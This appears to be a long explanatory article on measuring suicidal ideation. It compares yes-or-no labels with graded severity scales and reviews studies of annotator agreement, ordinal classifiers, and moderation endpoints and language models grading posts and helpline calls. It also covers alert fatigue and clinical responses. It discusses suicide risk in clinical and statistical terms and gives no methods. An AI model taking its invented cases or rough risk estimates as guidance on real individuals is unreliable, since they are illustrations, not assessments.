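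Whether suicidal ideation passes or persists matters for care because the usual response is designed for a crisis. According to *Wavering between life and death* (2025), services first offer immediate help and try to keep the person safe, sometimes by coercion. This can be very effective when distress or a social problem has caused the wish to die and treatment can relieve it, but for a considerable group of people the wish persists.

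Under guidance from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, clinicians rate acute and chronic risk separately, each as low, intermediate or high. Before Tomas began planning, a clinician might have rated his chronic risk as high and his acute risk as lower. Once he had a plan and some intention to act, his acute risk would rise and his chronic risk would stay high, but a yes-or-no label for suicidal ideation would be "present" throughout.

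A severity score also can't show whether someone has become worse this week or has been at the same level for a decade. Vanhie and colleagues studied people at a Belgian centre for patients with severe mental illness and a persistent wish to die, who had spent an average of 14 years in mental health services. Their average score on the Beck scale was 21.8 out of 38, higher than in almost all the comparison samples of patients. Many also had mixed feelings. Of those who fully agreed that they wanted to die, fewer than half fully rejected the statement that they wanted to live.

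### How long is chronic?

Researchers don't agree on what counts as chronic or persistent ideation. Spangenberg, Teismann and Höller (2025), in *Thinking About Suicide for a Long Time*, reviewed 40 studies and found that only three gave a real definition or description. Most counted ideation as persistent if it was present at several assessments or over a set period, ranging from 12 weeks to ten years. In a Korean study of patients with depression and ideation, 77% met a 12-week criterion. In an American general-population study with a ten-year follow-up, ideation persisted in 35% of those who had reported it at the start.

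This method combines two or more yes-or-no labels into one label for chronic ideation. It can count someone as persistent after one passing thought before each of two surveys, and record no ideation in someone who thought of suicide every day for a year between them. Spangenberg and colleagues chose the word "persistent" because "chronic" may be stigmatising. They cite a survey in which 86.5% of mental health professionals had worked with patients with persistent suicidal ideation, so the lack of a definition affects everyday care.

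The Australian Ten to Men study shows how much the result depends on the rule for assigning the label. In *Examining the chronicity of suicidal thoughts and behaviors among Australian males*, Haregu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed males who said in 2013–14 that they had ever had suicidal thoughts. Three later surveys, the last in 2022–23, covered the previous 12 months. Of the 1,049 who took part in all three, 65.5% reported no suicidal thoughts in any survey, 22.3% reported them once, 8.1% twice and 4.1% all three times.

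Haregu and colleagues counted anyone with at least one later "yes" as chronic, which gives 34.5%. Requiring a "yes" every time would give 4.1%. The surveys covered only three of the nine years, so some men with no later "yes" may have had suicidal thoughts in the years not covered. More than 60% of those who reported lifetime suicidal thoughts at the start were not in the four-survey group, so the true share could be higher or lower.

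The Chronic Suicidal Ideation Inventory-5 is a questionnaire designed to measure chronic ideation directly. Garakani, Buono and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a new scale to measure chronic suicidal ideation*, adapted its five questions from a scale for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The questions cover how much time suicidal thoughts take up, how much they interfere with activities, how much distress they cause, how hard the person tries to resist them, and how much control the person has over them. The researchers also examined how the answers related to the 2, 6, 12 and 24 months before a hospital admission.

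In 97 inpatients with mood disorders, the five answers were closely correlated (Cronbach's alpha 0.91), and a single factor explained 75% of the variance in the total. The score was not significantly associated with the current severity of depression, which suggests that it measures more than how depressed someone is during an episode. It was not significantly associated with past suicide attempts either. The inventory may therefore be useful for describing a person's ongoing experience, but these results don't support using it to estimate the risk of an attempt.

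According to Spangenberg and colleagues, Garakani and colleagues define chronic ideation as lasting at least 24 months without reaching active ideation, intent or a plan. This definition excludes people whose ideation is both long-lasting and active, such as Tomas, who has thought about killing himself for three years.

### The period in the question

Every question about suicidal ideation covers some period, such as this moment, the past two weeks, the past year or a lifetime, and the period can decide who is "positive". In two more invented examples, Lena had a week of suicidal thoughts four months ago and has had none since, and Omar had a suicidal crisis 15 years ago and recovered fully.

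| Person | Right now | Past two weeks | Past year | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas | Yes, at most moments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mara | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lena | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | No | No | No | Yes |

In the table, a wish not to wake up counts as ideation. Prevalence among the same four people can then be 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, though nothing about them has changed.

Asking about a short period suits a decision about tonight, but it misses people like Mara, whose bad moments last minutes. Asking about a long period identifies more people, but it includes those who have recovered and depends more on memory. A classifier trained on lifetime answers would learn to flag Omar, even if it were used to detect a current crisis.

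Older answers are still useful for judging risk. In the 2016 study of item 9 in four American health systems, a positive answer was associated with two to five times the usual risk for at least 18 months. So if a patient answers "several days" in January and "not at all" in March, the record should keep the January answer.

### The same alert at every visit

Suppose Tomas sees his doctor once a month for three years and has suicidal thoughts throughout, but begins to work out a plan only in the last month. A yes-or-no question gives 36 identical positives. If the clinic's software turns each one into an alert, the staff see 35 alerts before the one that matters most. This can cause alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to alerts that come too often.

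A graded measure helps only if it grades the feature that changes. Tomas would score 3 on item 9 at all 36 visits, since his thoughts come nearly every day. On the C-SSRS, he might be at level 2 for the first 35 visits and level 5 at the last.

A clinic could instead alert staff only when someone's ideation changes, but that would be dangerous on its own because it would miss patients whose ideation stays severe. MDedge's *Distinct suicidal thought patterns flag those at highest risk* reports on a study that grouped patients by the course of their ideation over time. Patients with chronic severe ideation had a higher risk of a suicide attempt or death than patients whose ideation faded quickly, as did patients with highly variable ideation. The chronic and fast-fading groups had similar severity at the start, so one rating at the first visit would not have separated them. Only 13 people in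 the cohort died by suicide or suspected suicide, so the comparison probably rests mainly on attempts.

An alert for change also has to allow for ordinary fluctuation. If a patient rates how they feel right now at each visit, the difference between two visits includes the hourly changes that the phone studies found. A rise of one standard deviation may mean very little, because differences that large are common even when nothing lasting has changed. Asking about the worst point since the last visit, as clinicians can with the C-SSRS follow-up form, avoids some of this noise and also picks up a crisis that passed before the appointment.

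## Can classifiers learn graded labels?

An alert for worsening suicidal ideation needs a severity grade at every contact. A C-SSRS interview gives one directly, but a classifier that reads posts, call transcripts or clinical notes has to infer it from the text. Researchers have worked on this for about a decade. Their models can rank texts roughly by severity but often get the exact level wrong, especially at the milder end of the scale.

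### Why confidence is not severity

The score from a classifier trained on a binary label reflects how likely the label is to be "present", not how severe the ideation is, so plain wording can raise the score more than greater danger does.

Suppose Mara writes openly that last night she wished she would not wake up. Tomas writes only that everything is arranged now and nobody needs to worry about him. A perfect model might give these invented probabilities for what each writer is thinking.

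| | No ideation | Passive ideation | Active ideation, no plan | Plan with intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara's text | 2% | 95% | 2% | 1% |
| Tomas's text | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |

A binary model that counts any ideation as "present" gives the total of the last three columns, which is 98% for Mara and 60% for Tomas. With a cut-off of 70%, a clinic would contact Mara but not Tomas, although his text is forty times as likely as hers to come from someone with a plan. Better calibration wouldn't help, because both scores are already correct probabilities that some ideation is present. The clinic needs the probability of each level, which a binary model doesn't provide.

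### One score, several thresholds

An ordinal model is designed for ordered levels. It computes one score, s, for each text and compares it with several thresholds, one for each step up the scale. Four levels, numbered 0 to 3, need three thresholds, and the probability that a text is at level k or higher is

P(level ≥ k) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(θₖ − s)),

where θₖ is the threshold for level k. If the thresholds are −1, 1 and 3 and a text scores 1.5, the formula gives 92% for level 1 or higher, 62% for level 2 or higher and 18% for level 3. Subtracting each figure from the one before it, starting from 100%, gives the probability of each level: 8% for level 0, 30% for level 1, 44% for level 2 and 18% for level 3. A binary classifier is the same model with one threshold.

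Each training example has three yes-or-no labels, one for each threshold. A post at level 2 is a "yes" for the first two thresholds and a "no" for the third. All three labels adjust the same score, so the model can use the many mild examples to learn about the few severe ones. Because the thresholds are ordered, the model can never rate a plan as more likely than ideation of any kind.

*Hierarchical Dual-Head Model for Suicide Risk Assessment via MentalRoBERTa* (2025) describes a model that gets half of its training signal from CORAL, an objective that uses the order of the levels. The other half comes from two objectives that ignore that order, one of which is meant to stop common levels from dominating.

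Researchers can also build the order of the levels into the training labels. Sawhney, Joshi and colleagues argued in *Towards ordinal suicide ideation detection on social media* (2021) that some wrong levels are more wrong than others, so they replaced the single correct answer with a spread of probabilities. For a post in the middle of five levels, for example, the target might be 50% for that level, 18% for each neighbour and 7% for each end. The model is then penalised less for predicting a neighbouring level than a distant one.

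Using a single score limits how a model can distribute probability across the levels. The thresholds are the same for every text, so a model that can assign a 95% probability to passive ideation in Mara's case needs a wide gap between its first two thresholds. With that gap, it can't split its probability between "no ideation" and "plan with intent", as Tomas's text requires. A model with a separate output for each level can make that split, but it has to learn the order of the levels from the data.

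### How to judge a graded prediction

Two common measures are macro F1 and quadratic-weighted kappa. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each level, so a rare level counts as much as a common one, but it ignores how far off a wrong answer is. Quadratic-weighted kappa penalizes errors by the square of the distance between the predicted and labeled levels.

Suppose two models grade eight posts, two at each of four levels.

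| True level | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Model B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Both models grade half the posts correctly, and both have a macro F1 of 0.50, because each level has one correct prediction, one miss and one false alarm. Kappa compares a model's total squared error with the total expected if the same predictions were matched to posts at random, which is 20 on average for either model. Model A's squared errors add up to 4, so its kappa is 1 − 4/20 = 0.80. Model B's add up to 20, partly because it graded one of the most severe posts as showing no risk, so its kappa is 1 − 20/20 = 0.

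Another limitation of kappa is that it penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, although mistaking a plan for a passing wish is usually more dangerous than the reverse. Readers therefore need the counts of each kind of error as well.

### Do people agree on the grades?

A model can't learn a grade reliably if annotators assign it inconsistently. Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018), in *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings*, tested annotators' consistency in assessing people who had posted in SuicideWatch. Annotators rated each person's risk as none, low, moderate or severe, following detailed instructions to consider thoughts, feelings, logistics (such as talk of a method) and context (such as past attempts or isolation).

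Four experts in suicide risk each rated 245 users. Their agreement averaged 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, just above the usual standard of 0.80. On this scale, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two experts with detailed instructions reached 0.84, and the two with only short definitions and their own training reached 0.77. Crowd workers, who also had the detailed instructions, reached 0.55.

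The crowd workers did well at the ends of the scale and badly in the middle. Judged against the experts' consensus, they placed 29 of 36 no-risk users and 34 of 44 severe-risk users correctly, but only 13 of 50 low-risk users and 47 of 115 moderate-risk users. They rated 51 of the moderate-risk users as severe. Their macro F1 was 0.50, so even people who have read careful instructions can score low on this measure.

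Zirikly, Resnik and colleagues (2019) used this corpus for a competition, which they describe in *CLPsych 2019 Shared Task*. They wanted graded predictions because a binary screen would flag far more people than clinicians could help. Fifteen teams took part, and the organisers used the crowd workers' labels for both training and testing.

When the teams graded users from their SuicideWatch posts, the winning entry had a macro F1 of 0.48, but its F1 for separating users at no risk from everyone else was 0.92. The second score is high partly because 93 of the 125 test users were at some risk, so a program that flagged everyone would have scored 0.85. The winner's F1 was 0.74 for no risk, 0.24 for low, 0.40 for moderate and 0.54 for severe. Most entries rated too many moderate-risk users as severe, as the crowd workers had done.

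The other widely used graded corpus comes from *Knowledge-aware Assessment of Severity of Suicide Risk for Early Intervention* (Gaur, Alambo and colleagues, 2019). Four psychiatrists placed 500 Reddit users on five levels: supportive, indicator, ideation, behaviour and attempt. The researchers adapted the scale from the C-SSRS and added the lowest two levels because the clinical categories didn't fit everyone who writes in a forum. Ideation is only one level on this scale, whereas the C-SSRS divides ideation itself into five. A follow-up study, *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality on Reddit using C-SSRS* (2021), removed the users at the "indicator" level because annotators disagreed too much when labelling individual posts.

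With training, annotators can agree on finer distinctions. For *PsyGUARD*, Qiu, Ma and Lan (2024) had three psychology students label 14,800 Chinese texts, mostly from counselling conversations. The categories separate passive ideation, active ideation, a plan, preparation and an attempt. In early trials, the students' kappa was between 0.51 and 0.57. After they had discussed their disagreements and the researchers had revised the categories, kappa was above 0.7 in every large batch. Agreement on the finer distinctions was probably lower than that, because more than 70% of the labels were "irrelevant", which the students found easier to assign.

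*PsyGUARD* also has few examples of the severe levels, which makes them hard to learn. The students found 1,379 cases of passive ideation and 1,430 of active ideation, but only 155 plans and 22 cases of preparation.

### Can a moderation score serve as a grade?

Companies that run forums and chatbots often use a moderation endpoint, a service that scores messages for harmful content such as self-harm. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) tested how well such scores indicate severity. They collected 516 SuicideWatch posts during one week in May 2026, and Kim, a psychiatrist, assigned each post to one of four levels, each linked to a clinical response.

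| Level | What the post contains | Response | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A mention of suicide without personal risk, such as worry about a friend | Make resources available | 127 |
| Ideation | Passive ideation, hopelessness or vague thoughts of death | Direct contact, safety planning and follow-up | 54 |
| Behaviour | Active ideation with signs such as a method or urgency | Prompt evaluation | 123 |
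| Attempt | A past or imminent attempt, or an acute crisis | Emergency care | 212 |

"Behaviour" is broader here than in the C-SSRS, which counts thinking about a method as ideation. "Attempt" is also broad, covering past and imminent attempts.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint gives separate scores between 0 and 1 for self-harm, intent to self-harm and instructions for self-harm. Krishnan and colleagues converted these scores into four levels in two ways. The first method applied cut-offs of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70 to the higher of the self-harm and intent scores. The second applied cut-offs to a weighted sum of all three scores. For comparison, they gave the same posts to general language models with a prompt by Kim that defined each level. They also trained several simpler models on the posts.

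| Method | Macro F1, four levels | Quadratic-weighted kappa | F1, behaviour or attempt against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation, weighted sum | 0.395 | 0.604 | 0.860 |
| MentalBERT, trained on the posts | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.818 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 0.498 | 0.684 | 0.855 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 0.505 | 0.631 | 0.789 |
| Claude Fable 5, prompted | 0.520 | 0.656 | 0.773 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 0.562 | 0.696 | 0.836 |

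The best prompted model reached a macro F1 of 0.562 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.60), compared with 0.395 (0.35 to 0.44) for the best moderation result. The intervals do not overlap, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gap.

The last column reverses the ranking. The moderation score separated the two higher levels from the two lower ones better than any other method. But about two-thirds of the posts were at the higher levels, so a program that put every post there would score 0.79. The moderation score's 0.860 is modestly better. Claude Fable 5 scored below 0.79, which is possible only if it placed some higher-level posts at the lower levels.

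Most of the moderation score's errors overstated severity. With the weighted sum, it graded 69 of the 123 "behaviour" posts and 21 of the 54 "ideation" posts as "attempt". If a service acted on these grades, more than a third of the people with passive ideation or general despair would get an emergency response. So many top-level alerts could also cause alert fatigue among reviewers.

The prompted models more often erred in the other direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised only 94 of the 212 "attempt" posts, even with a prompt that told it to choose the higher level when in doubt. The moderation score had an F1 of 0.71 to 0.73 on that level, compared with 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.57 for the older GPT-4o. So a service that only wants to find the most severe posts wouldn't clearly gain from switching to a prompted model. The prompted models were more useful for telling the other levels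 apart.

Every method did worst on "Ideation", the level where Mara's post would belong, and none had an F1 above about 0.32 on it. Two of the trained models never predicted it. One reason is that the corpus has only 54 such posts. Another is that a wish not to exist reads much like general despair, and a single post may not contain enough information to tell them apart.

### What improves the grades

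More capable models didn't grade better in this test. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, which reason at length before they answer, both scored below the smaller and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. Asking Haiku to reason step by step lowered its macro F1 from 0.562 to 0.435. A majority vote of three models also didn't beat the best single model.

With 32 labelled posts in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5's quadratic-weighted kappa rose from 0.70 to 0.77, while its macro F1 hardly changed. Its ratings were closer to the correct level, but it was not much better at identifying each level exactly. Kim also labelled the examples, so part of the gain may be a closer match to one psychiatrist's habits.

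Krishnan and colleagues repeated the test on 405 single sentences that a clinician had written to represent the four levels. The prompted models did much better on these, with kappas between 0.80 and 0.90, and GPT-5.5 had the highest. Step-by-step reasoning raised Haiku's accuracy from 72% to 77%, although its kappa fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Short, clear sentences are easier to grade than long forum posts, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would grade real messages.

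The moderation score had a kappa of only about 0.40 on the sentences, and its F1 for the two higher levels fell to between 0.40 and 0.43. Krishnan and colleagues attribute the fall to milder sentences that the service rated too high, but the service must also have missed some severe ones. A third of the sentences were at the higher levels, so rating every sentence as severe would have missed none of them and given an F1 of 0.50.

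### How far to trust the benchmark

Kim wrote the prompt and the definitions of the levels, then labelled all 516 posts, so the labels could not have shaped the prompt. Even so, a model that follows Kim's prompt has an advantage when it is tested on agreement with Kim. Two other psychiatrists from the same hospital department independently labelled 20 of the posts. Their kappas with Kim and with each other were between 0.94 and 0.96, and no two labels for the same post differed by more than one level. This agreement is encouraging, but the other 496 labels rest on Kim's judgement alone.

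The comparison also changes both the definitions and the type of model. The prompted models were general language models given Kim's definitions, while the moderation endpoint had no definitions and was built for another job. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the same language models with a vague prompt, which would show how much the definitions contributed. Three versions of the detailed prompt for Gemini 2.5 Flash gave macro F1 scores within about 0.02 of each other, so the exact wording seems to matter little once the levels have definitions.

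The researchers also set the cut-offs for the moderation scores by hand. Cut-offs fitted to labelled posts might do better, and a higher cut-off for "attempt" would have put fewer "behaviour" posts in that category. But no choice of cut-offs could fix the problem entirely, because the scores for "ideation" and "behaviour" posts overlapped heavily, even though the typical score rose with severity. That overlap is the best direct evidence here that a score built for flagging content is an unreliable measure of severity.

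Every post in the benchmark came from a forum for people in crisis, so it can't show how often a method would raise a false alarm among the millions of everyday messages that moderation endpoints were made to screen. The proportions of the four levels don't reflect the forum, because the researchers looked for posts at under-represented levels. Nobody knows what happened to the people who wrote the posts, so a high score shows agreement with a psychiatrist's reading of one post, not the ability to predict an attempt.

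### Good at "whether", poor at "how severe"

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMH-BENCH*, also compared graded and binary performance, using the five-level corpus of 500 Reddit users. They tested twelve language models, six of them specialised for medicine or mental health. They then used the same answers to score how well each model distinguished users with no suicide risk from users with some. The table shows six of the twelve.

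| Model | Macro F1, five levels | F1, risk or no risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Meditron3-70B (medical) | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| PsycoLLM (mental health) | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Simpsybot (mental health) | 0.22 | 0.48 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Meditron3-70B and PsycoLLM had the same F1 for classifying risk as present or absent, but their graded scores ranged from 0.46 down to 0.25. The binary score alone would give no reason to choose one model over another. The specialised models also tended to underestimate severity, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

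Models that are good at recognising a crisis aren't necessarily good at grading it. When Xiong and colleagues asked the models to name the type of crisis in a message, GPT-4o-mini ranked first and GPT-5.1 seventh. On the five-level scale, GPT-5.1 ranked second and GPT-4o-mini fourth. The corpus has been public since 2019, so some of the models may have seen parts of it in training, which would make them look better at grading than they are.

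The best graded scores of 2026, 0.56 and 0.57, are only a little above the winning 0.48 of 2019. The gap doesn't measure how much the models have improved, because the corpora, scales and annotators all differ. The 2019 entries were also trained on hundreds of labelled users, while the prompted models were given only instructions. The similar scores may partly reflect a limit in the labels, because a model can't agree with annotators much better than careful annotators agree with one another.

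### A helpline that records the C-SSRS

Most graded corpora depend on what an annotator infers from a post. A helpline can provide better labels because its operators question callers directly. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) studied calls to Lebanon's national lifeline, where operators record the five C-SSRS ideation items during the call. Software at the helpline transcribed the recordings and removed names, so no audio left the service. The researchers also translated the transcripts into English to compare models in both languages.

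They then reduced the five levels to two yes-or-no outcomes. A call was "at-risk" if the caller reported a wish to be dead or thoughts of suicide without a method, intent or plan (levels 1 and 2). It was "high-risk" if the caller reported a method, some intent or a plan (levels 3 to 5). The shortage of data helps explain this choice. Operators had recorded all five items in only 280 of the 438 calls where they recorded any, and only about 90 calls were high-risk, an average of about 30 for each of the three levels.

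Two yes-or-no outcomes keep more information than one. Together they work like an ordinal scale with two thresholds, so a clinician can see whether a caller has gone beyond general thoughts. But Ma and colleagues trained a separate model for each outcome, so one model can predict a plan while the other predicts no ideation.

The researchers fine-tuned language models on 80% of the calls and tested them on the rest.

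| Main model for each language | Outcome | High- or at-risk calls found | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | At-risk | 29 of 39 | 10 of 36 | 0.82 |
| Arabic | High-risk | 12 of 18 | 3 of 42 | 0.91 |
| English translation | At-risk | 30 of 39 | 9 of 36 | 0.87 |
| English translation | High-risk | 16 of 18 | 6 of 42 | 0.93 |

The more severe outcome was easier to identify, even though it was rarer. Ma and colleagues suggest that people talk about a method or a plan directly, while milder ideation sounds like the general distress common in helpline calls. This fits the results for "ideation" in *Beyond the Flag* and for low risk in the 2019 competition. But smaller Arabic models showed the opposite pattern. The test also had only 18 high-risk calls, so one call changes the share found by more than five percentage points, and the two outcomes covered partly different calls.

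In the study, one small model answered "no" to every high-risk question and had a macro F1 of 0.41, while other models answered "yes" to every at-risk question and had a macro F1 of 0.34. Both kinds of model are useless, and the score alone doesn't show that they fail in opposite ways. Anyone who reports macro F1 should also report the share of true cases that the model found.

The labels are the operators' own assessments, so at best the models reproduce what operators wrote down. One wrong "yes" makes the whole outcome positive. The sample also left out calls longer than ten minutes, which may include some of the most serious ones.

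### Clinical notes

Clinical notes could be a richer source, because they summarise a whole conversation with a patient. Li and colleagues gave 500 psychiatric notes separate yes-or-no labels, which can be combined into a crude two-step scale. Of the 294 notes with ideation, 178 also recorded an attempt, and 96 had no other label. A clinician could treat the first group as more serious than the second.

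The best model had an F1 of 0.86 for both ideation and attempts, so it could probably place many notes on such a scale. But the scale would grade a patient's history of behaviour rather than the ideation itself. The models also read only the first part of long notes, which made up about one in seven notes, and could have missed details recorded near the end.

### What the grades leave out

"Graded" means different things in these corpora. Shing and colleagues grade the overall risk of an attempt, as judged by an annotator. Gaur and colleagues, Krishnan and colleagues, and *PsyGUARD* mark steps from a mention of suicide to an attempt. Ma and colleagues mark whether a caller has a method, intent or plan. None of the scales measures how often the thoughts come, how long they last each time, or how many months or years they have persisted.

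The most detailed scheme in *Beyond the Flag* also leaves out how often the person has suicidal thoughts, how long they have had them and how well they can control them. For one experiment, Krishnan and colleagues had a model rate each post on eight dimensions, including the specificity of a plan, hopelessness, past attempts and protective factors. One dimension concerns time, but it measures how imminent the danger seems.

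In the years before he began to plan, Tomas had thoughts of killing himself almost every day and could not stop them. On the four-level scale in *Beyond the Flag*, a post about those thoughts would count as "ideation", because it mentions no method, plan or urgency. A post about Mara's two bad evenings would get the same label, even from a model that had learned the scale perfectly. The label would not reflect how often the thoughts occur, although frequency is the feature with the most evidence behind it, from more than a million answers to PHQ-9 item 9.

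Posting histories could in principle show whether suicidal ideation persists, because each post has a date, but the way researchers label them makes this harder to see. Shing and colleagues told annotators never to lower a rating, so a person who wrote about being in danger and later wrote that the danger had passed kept the higher grade. The histories are also short. In the sample that the experts rated, users at severe risk averaged about two SuicideWatch posts each, and users at no risk about one.

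The simplest remedy is to ask people about the duration and intensity of their suicidal thoughts. Few people write down how many hours a day they think about suicide, but many can say when asked. The phone study of psychiatric inpatients described earlier asked about both, and its models classified the duration and intensity of ideation about as well as its presence.

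## What happens in clinics when an alert is yes or no?

A clinic may ask patients about suicidal thoughts, or use a classifier to detect them, and show staff only an alert reading "ideation present". How much staff can conclude from that alert depends largely on how rare suicide is, even among people who have thought about it.

### Ten thousand patients

*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, a meta-analysis by McHugh and colleagues, provides realistic values for the calculation. It treats a "yes" to suicidal ideation as a test for later suicide. Among current and former psychiatric patients, the test had a sensitivity of 46% and a specificity of 81%. In other groups, such as primary care patients and the general population, sensitivity was 22% and specificity was 96%.

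In a hypothetical group of 10,000 psychiatric patients, 50 die by suicide within a year. The test flags 23 of those 50 (46%) and about 1,890 of the other 9,950 (19%). About 1 in 83 of the 1,913 flagged patients therefore dies by suicide, compared with about 1 in 300 of the 8,087 patients who are not flagged (27 deaths).

The second and third rows of the table repeat the calculation with lower suicide rates. The second row uses the rate during an episode of care in the Scottish study of 1,000 psychiatric referrals, and the third uses Scotland's general suicide rate for 2021.

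| 10,000 people from | Deaths by suicide | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts followed by suicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A psychiatric emergency department, over a year | 50 | 23 | 1,890 | 1 in 83 |
| Referrals to psychiatry, during an episode of care | 6.6 | 3 | 1,900 | 1 in 630 |
| The general population, over a year | 1.4 | 0.3 | 400 | 1 in 1,300 |

These figures are rough because results varied widely across the studies that McHugh and colleagues pooled. Sensitivity ranged from 0% to 97%, probably in part because teams used different thresholds for counting ideation as present. Studies that recorded ideation in more of their participants had higher sensitivity and lower specificity, as one would expect from a looser threshold.

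Now split the 1,913 alerts by grade. In the four studies that recorded suicide plans, people with a plan had 8.51 times the odds of suicide of people without one (95% confidence interval 5.51 to 13.06). The odds ratio was 3.01 in the two studies that recorded a wish to die, and 3.2 in the 65 that did not specify the kind of ideation. Assume that one flagged patient in ten, or 191 people, has a plan. At these low risks, an odds ratio of 8.51 means a risk about 8.2 times as high. If p is the risk for everyone without a plan, then

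(191 × 8.2 × p) + (9,809 × p) = 50,

so p is about 0.44% and the risk for people with a plan is about 3.6%.

| Group | People | Deaths by suicide | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation with a plan | 191 | 7 | 1 in 27 |
| Ideation without a plan | 1,722 | 16 | 1 in 108 |
| No ideation reported | 8,087 | 27 | 1 in 300 |

The yes-or-no alert gives the first two groups the same risk, 1 in 83, although one has about four times the risk of the other. A nurse with time for 191 calls who starts with the patients who have a plan would reach 7 of the people who will die by suicide that year, compared with only 2 or 3 if the nurse called flagged patients in random order. The grade helps much more with deciding whom to call first than with predicting who will die, because 184 of the 191 patients with a plan would not die by suicide that year, and an alert only for patients with a plan would miss 43 of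 the 50 deaths.

The one-in-ten share is an assumption, but doubling it barely changes the risk for people with a plan (about 1 in 31). A bigger weakness is that the odds ratio comes from four studies, which also counted suicide threats as plans.

### A real emergency department

In *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*, Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues (2022) report on Stockholm's only psychiatric emergency department, where staff were instructed to screen every patient with the short version of the C-SSRS. The researchers then checked the national death register for all 18,684 patients. The journal article counts 107 suicide deaths within a year, more than the 67 in the summary of this study by the scale's developers.

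Level 3, thoughts that include a method, was the cut-off that best balanced sensitivity and specificity. Of the 3,776 patients at or above it, 7 died by suicide within a week (about 1 in 540) and 37 within a year (about 1 in 100). The cut-off's sensitivity was 57% for deaths within a week and 41% for deaths within a year. About a fifth of patients had no complete rating, so the researchers estimated the missing answers.

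The clinicians admitted 28% of the patients whom the scale's guidelines put at low risk, 30% of those at moderate risk and 51% of those at high risk, so they did not simply follow the grades. The low-risk group seems to include people with no ideation at all, some of whom must have needed admission for other reasons, such as psychosis.

### Are the false alerts false?

In these calculations, a "false" alert means only that the person did not die by suicide in the period, though something may still have been wrong. McHugh and colleagues found that ideation predicts suicide poorly, but they still call asking about it a central skill, because a patient who reports such thoughts is telling the clinician about their distress.

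There is also some evidence that people a classifier wrongly flags are in more danger than people it does not flag. Haghish, Laeng and Czajkowski (2023), in *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?*, trained a model on a 1992 survey of Norwegian adolescents to recognise those who had ever attempted suicide. Among adolescents in the test group who had reported no attempt, those the model flagged were at least 2.96 times as likely as the rest to report a first attempt by 1994.

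The gap widened as the researchers raised the cut-off. At a specificity of 60%, the wrongly flagged adolescents had about three times the risk of the unflagged, and at stricter cut-offs the ratio reached 7.22. So the score still ranked people above the cut-off, and a yes-or-no alert would have discarded that ranking. However, the researchers trained the model on past attempts, not on ideation. Many of the adolescents dropped out or skipped the question about attempts in 1994, and those who did may have differed from the rest.

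### Responding too much

If nearly every alert is false in the narrow sense, an emergency response to each one will mostly reach people who didn't need it. In *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide*, Hayward and colleagues estimate what this would mean for a Scottish service with the equivalent of six full-time consultants and 3,045 referrals in a year. Based on the rate in the 1,000 referrals they recorded, about 1,400 of the year's referrals would have involved suicidal ideation, and admitting all of them would have meant 27 admissions a week.

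Their definition made the group especially large. Staff recorded any degree of ideation as present, from resignation about not waking up to a firm commitment to suicide. Hayward and colleagues chose this broad definition because people use the term that loosely in practice. Two patients died, and the odds ratio has a confidence interval from 0.29 to 126, which is consistent with no association or a very large one. The data therefore can't support their conclusion that ideation is only very weakly associated with suicide. But their argument about beds depends only on how common ideation is, which the study measured well, and how rare suicide is.

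They also suspect that admission itself can do harm by adding to the feelings of defeat and entrapment that may drive suicide. They cite a study in which people who had been admitted to psychiatric hospital had 44 times the suicide risk of people with no psychiatric treatment. This is weak evidence of harm, since hospitals admit the people in most danger. The Stockholm data have the same problem. Among patients at level 3 or above, 24 of the 1,928 who were admitted died by suicide within a year, against 13 of the 1,848 who were not. Either clinicians picked out the patients at higher risk, or admission protected nobody, or both. The confidence interval for the difference also includes zero.

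Too strong a response may also lead patients to hide suicidal thoughts, since fear of being hospitalized is a known reason for denying them. None of these studies measured whether patients disclosed less.

### What clinicians expect from an alert

For *Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice* (2022), Bentley, Zuromski and colleagues held ten focus groups in early 2020 with 40 clinicians at a large Boston hospital who would receive the alerts. Most worked in psychiatry, and others worked in primary care, emergency medicine and obstetrics. The clinicians tried a mock screen that showed a patient's risk score, calculated from medical records, along with the main factors behind it and the estimated risk of an attempt in the next 90 days.

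Most liked the idea, especially as a way to find patients whom ordinary questions miss. They worried mainly about what would follow an alert.

| Theme | Groups that raised it (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Legal liability | 10 |
| Harm to patients, such as stigma or damaged trust | 8 |
| Alert fatigue | 7 |
| More emergency evaluations and admissions | 6 |
| Wish to see which factors lie behind a score | 10 |
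| Wish to see how a score changes over time | 9 |
| Wish to separate chronic factors from changing ones | 6 |

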